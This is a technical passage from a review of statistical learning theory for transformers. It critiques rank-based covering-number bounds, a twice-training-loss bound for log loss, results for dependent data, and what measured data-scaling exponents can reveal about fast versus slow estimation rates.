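The rank-based version is closer to a fast rate, because its log covering number grows only as log(1/δ). The multi-layer theorem correctly takes the logarithm once, but the single-layer versions again take it twice. However, the lemma that Li and colleagues quote from Truong gives too small a log covering number for matrices of rank r. It gives order r·log(1/δ), although a d × d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) free parameters. When r = d, for example, the lemma gives order d·log(1/δ) for the set of all d × d matrices, which have d² free entries and so need order d²·log(1/δ).

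Suppose a model has twelve layers with three matrices each, d = 1,000 and r = 10. The ranks add up to 360, but the matrices have 716,400 free parameters. With a million examples and constants set to one, a bound based on the sum of the ranks would be 0.005, while the corrected bound, which uses the parameter count, is 9.9. The corrected bound falls to 0.1 only at about 134 million examples. Low rank still helps, because full-rank matrices would have 36 million parameters. Depth also loosens the bound less than before, because the factor of 244 million is now inside a logarithm and contributes about 19.

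The part of the rank-based result that still holds is a remainder of order p·log n/n, where p is the number of free parameters. If the class is well-specified, this remainder bounds the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) over the best predictor in the class. Otherwise, the bound also includes the approximation error multiplied by a factor above 1. Any smooth model with p bounded parameters has such a bound, and attention affects only p and the constants inside the logarithm.

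The extensions to unbounded inputs have the same problems. For inputs whose size exceeds x with probability of order x^(−β), the paper cuts off large inputs and states a rate of n^(−(β−2)/(β−1)). This is n^(−1/2) for β = 3 and n^(−2/3) for β = 4, so heavy tails would cancel much of the claimed gain even if the rest of the proof were sound. The stated rate also does not match the paper's cut-off of n^(1/(β−2)), because balancing a statistical error proportional to the cut-off against the truncation error gives a cut-off of n^(1/(β−1)).

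### Twice the training loss

Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, proves a 1/K bound for the log loss of a transformer. Fix one context and draw K independent next tokens from the true distribution. With high probability, the expected log loss for that context is at most

2·(average log loss on the K tokens) + c·G·(d + log(2S/δ))/K.

Here G bounds the loss, d is the pseudodimension of the class of scores, S is the number of generation steps and c is a constant.

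The factor of 2 is harmless if the loss can be near zero, but in text it usually can't. Suppose "boy" and "girl" each follow a context with probability 1/2. The best possible log loss is then log 2, or about 0.69. As K grows, the bound for a perfect model tends to 1.39, which is the loss of a model that gives each word a probability of 1/4. So although the remainder shrinks as 1/K, the bound never rules out an excess loss of 0.69.

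Bai's proof uses what Bai calls a Bernstein condition, that the variance of the loss is at most G times its mean, which holds for any loss between 0 and G. The condition that gives fast excess-risk rates is instead about the difference in loss from f*. Bai calls the factor of 2 unavoidable unless the model can fit the data perfectly, but the proof allows any factor 1 + η with η > 0. As with the earlier non-sharp bounds, choosing the best η returns the rate to 1/√K.

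The assumptions also restrict which models the theorem covers. The scores must be small enough, relative to the vocabulary size, that every loss is at least a third of the logarithm of that size. For a vocabulary of 50,000, every loss must be at least 3.6, so the model can never give any token a probability above 2.7%. Dong and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.78 for a transformer on Wikitext-103, and a model with that loss would fall outside the theorem at this vocabulary size.

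K is also not the size of the training corpus. A long context usually occurs only once in a corpus, and Bai's class of parameters must be fixed before the K tokens are drawn. If the trained model is also fixed by then, the tokens are a test set, and a bound for that single function would not need d.

Using the variance of the loss can still improve the constants. The finite class considered earlier contains language models with a billion 16-bit parameters and losses of at most 15.4. If no model's loss has a variance above 9, then with 10¹² independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between training loss and risk by 1.14, and Bernstein's, which uses the variance, bounds it by 0.56. With 10¹⁴ examples, the bounds are 0.11 and 0.046. A hundred times as much data reduces Bernstein's bound about twelvefold, close to the tenfold reduction of the slow rate.

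The rate stays slow because the loss of even the Bayes predictor varies from token to token. If the next token is one word with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the Bayes predictor's loss is 0.11 or 2.30, with variance 0.43. More data cannot remove that variance. It cancels only when we compare models with similar predictions, and in a non-convex class, models with nearly equal risk can predict very differently.

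### Dependent data

The sample size in the bounds so far is the number of independent examples, but neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent. The usual substitute for independence is mixing, where the dependence between two parts of a sequence fades as the distance between them grows.

Limmer, Kratsios and colleagues, in *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees*, analyse transformers trained on a single path of a Markov process, one whose next state depends only on a bounded stretch of the past. The process must forget its starting point exponentially fast. For a fixed architecture with several heads and layer normalisation, they bound the largest gap between training loss and the risk at a future time by order

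(log(1/δ) + (log N)^(1/s))/√N

after N steps, for any smoothness order s. The constant depends on derivatives of the transformer up to order s, which tend to grow factorially. At a million steps, raising s from 2 to 4 lowers (log N)^(1/s) from 3.7 to 1.9, a gain that the larger constant can easily cancel.

This bound is uniform, so its 1/√N rate means the same thing as in the independent case. The labels are also an exact, smooth function of the state, unlike those in next-token prediction.

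*Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) bounds excess risk relative to the true regression function when labels are noisy. The transformer is trained on overlapping windows of a sequence, and its size grows with the sample size n. If the regression function has smoothness γ between 0 and 1 and each window contains D numbers in total, the rate for independent data is n^(−γ/(γ+D)), up to logarithms. Dependence that fades exponentially adds only further logarithms. If dependence fades only as k^(−r) over a distance k, the rate is slower. For γ = 1 and D = 10, the rate is n^(−0.091) with exponentially fading dependence and n^(−0.059) with r = 2, up to logarithms.

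The best possible exponent for independent data is 2γ/(2γ+D), or 0.167 in this example. Jiao and colleagues trace the shortfall to the softmax function. A transformer with p parameters can approximate the regression function to a squared error of p^(−2γ/D). Softmax involves exponentials, and for such classes the best available bound on the relevant measure of capacity grows as p². This makes the statistical error p²/n, and balancing the two errors gives their rate. With piecewise polynomial attention in place of softmax, capacity grows only as p, and balancing against p/n would give the optimal rate. Whether softmax really has the larger capacity is an open question, so the slower rate is not evidence that softmax transformers need more data.

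These results do not need a convex class because they compare the transformer with the Bayes predictor, and the approximation error vanishes as the model grows. A guarantee that compares it with the best member of a fixed class, and holds for all mixing sequences, cannot beat the 1/√n lower bound, because independent data are a special case of mixing data.

*On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* (Roy, Balasubramanian and Erdogdu, 2021), an earlier extension of Mendelson's small-ball argument, restricts ERM to closed convex classes for this reason. It covers data whose dependence at distance k is at most exp(−c·k^η). The proof divides the sequence into blocks and uses the number of blocks, N^(η/(1+η)), as the effective sample size. With η = 1, a million observations count as 1,000 blocks. A rate of one over the number of blocks would then be only 1/√N, so a slow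 rate in N can also come from how a proof handles dependence.

### What data-scaling exponents measure

Practitioners often plot test loss against the amount of training data, n, and find a power law. If its exponent measured how fast transformers learn from data, it could show whether that rate is 1/n or 1/√n in practice, whatever the theorems guarantee.

Havrilla and Liao, in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, trained language models with 125 million parameters on web text, SQL code and simple synthetic stories, using data sets spanning three orders of magnitude in size. The fitted exponents were between 0.1 and 0.15. They quote earlier measurements of 0.095 for GPT-2 and 0.28 for Chinchilla.

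All of these exponents are below 0.5, so they would imply a rate slower than the slow rate of 1/√n. For a fixed class with finitely many bounded parameters and a bounded loss, the excess risk of ERM must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The measured curves must therefore include something besides this excess risk.

Havrilla and Liao's theory identifies one such component. They assume that the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension d inside a larger space, and that the labels are a noiseless function on it with smoothness β of at most 1. For a transformer with p parameters, they bound the squared error of ERM by order

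p^(−2β/d) + p/n,

up to logarithms. The term p^(−2β/d) is approximation error and p/n is estimation error. Letting p grow as n^(d/(2β+d)) balances them and gives n^(−2β/(2β+d)). With β = 1 and d = 15, the exponent is 0.118, even though the estimation error for a fixed p falls as 1/n. A small exponent is thus compatible with a fast rate.

It is equally compatible with a slow one. Replacing p/n with √(p/n) and balancing again gives the exponent 2β/(4β+d). The next table compares these two terms with the p²/n term of Jiao and colleagues, for β = 1.

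| Estimation error | Exponent | d = 13 | d = 15 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p/n | 2/(2 + d) | 0.133 | 0.118 | 0.091 |
| √(p/n) | 2/(4 + d) | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.083 |
| p²/n | 1/(1 + d) | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.048 |

A fast estimation error with intrinsic dimension d = 15 gives the same exponent as a slow one with d = 13. Havrilla and Liao cannot measure d for text directly, so they estimate it from the model's internal representations of tokens. Their estimates for one collection of text rose from 15.6 to 20.0 as the model grew, and other estimates fell from 15.9 to 12.9 as sequences got longer. Their predictions match the measured exponents to within 0.02, which is too coarse to distinguish the fast rate from the slow one, since the two predictions differ by only 0.012 at d = 15.

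The experiments also kept the model size fixed, whereas the predicted exponent requires the model to grow with the data. For 125 million parameters, d = 15 and constants set to one, the approximation error is 0.083 at every sample size. The sum of the two errors falls from 0.208 to 0.096 as n rises from 10⁹ to 10¹⁰, and then only to 0.085 at 10¹¹. The apparent exponent is 0.34 over the first step and 0.05 over the second, so the bound does not predict a straight line on a log-log plot and does not explain a good straight-line fit observed at fixed model size.

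Test loss also includes the irreducible entropy of text, which flattens the curve further. If the reducible part is a third of the loss and falls as n^(−0.28), the total has a local exponent of 0.093. This drop from 0.28 to 0.093 almost exactly matches the gap between the quoted values for Chinchilla and GPT-2, although the two families differ in other ways. Subtracting an estimate of the entropy helps, but the fitted exponent then depends on that estimate.

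*Provable Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Nets* (Dhingra, 2025) proposes a bound of √(R/n), where R is the effective rank of the attention matrices, and argues that it agrees with observed power laws if R grows with data and model size. But almost any bound can match a scaling law if given enough freedom. Here, an exponent of 0.1 would need R to grow as n^0.8, and a different growth rate would fit a different exponent. The derivation also has a gap. The inequalities in the proof give a bound of order √R, and no step produces the factor 1/√n.

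To measure an estimation rate, an experiment would have to fix the architecture, use a sample size n well above the number of parameters, and subtract the risk of the best model in the class. That risk is known when another transformer of the same architecture generates the labels, but the class is then well-specified, and theory already predicts a fast rate for exact ERM. A more informative experiment would use a known target outside the class, such as 1.01x₁ − x₂ for a single head, which the experimenter can move closer to a tie as n grows.
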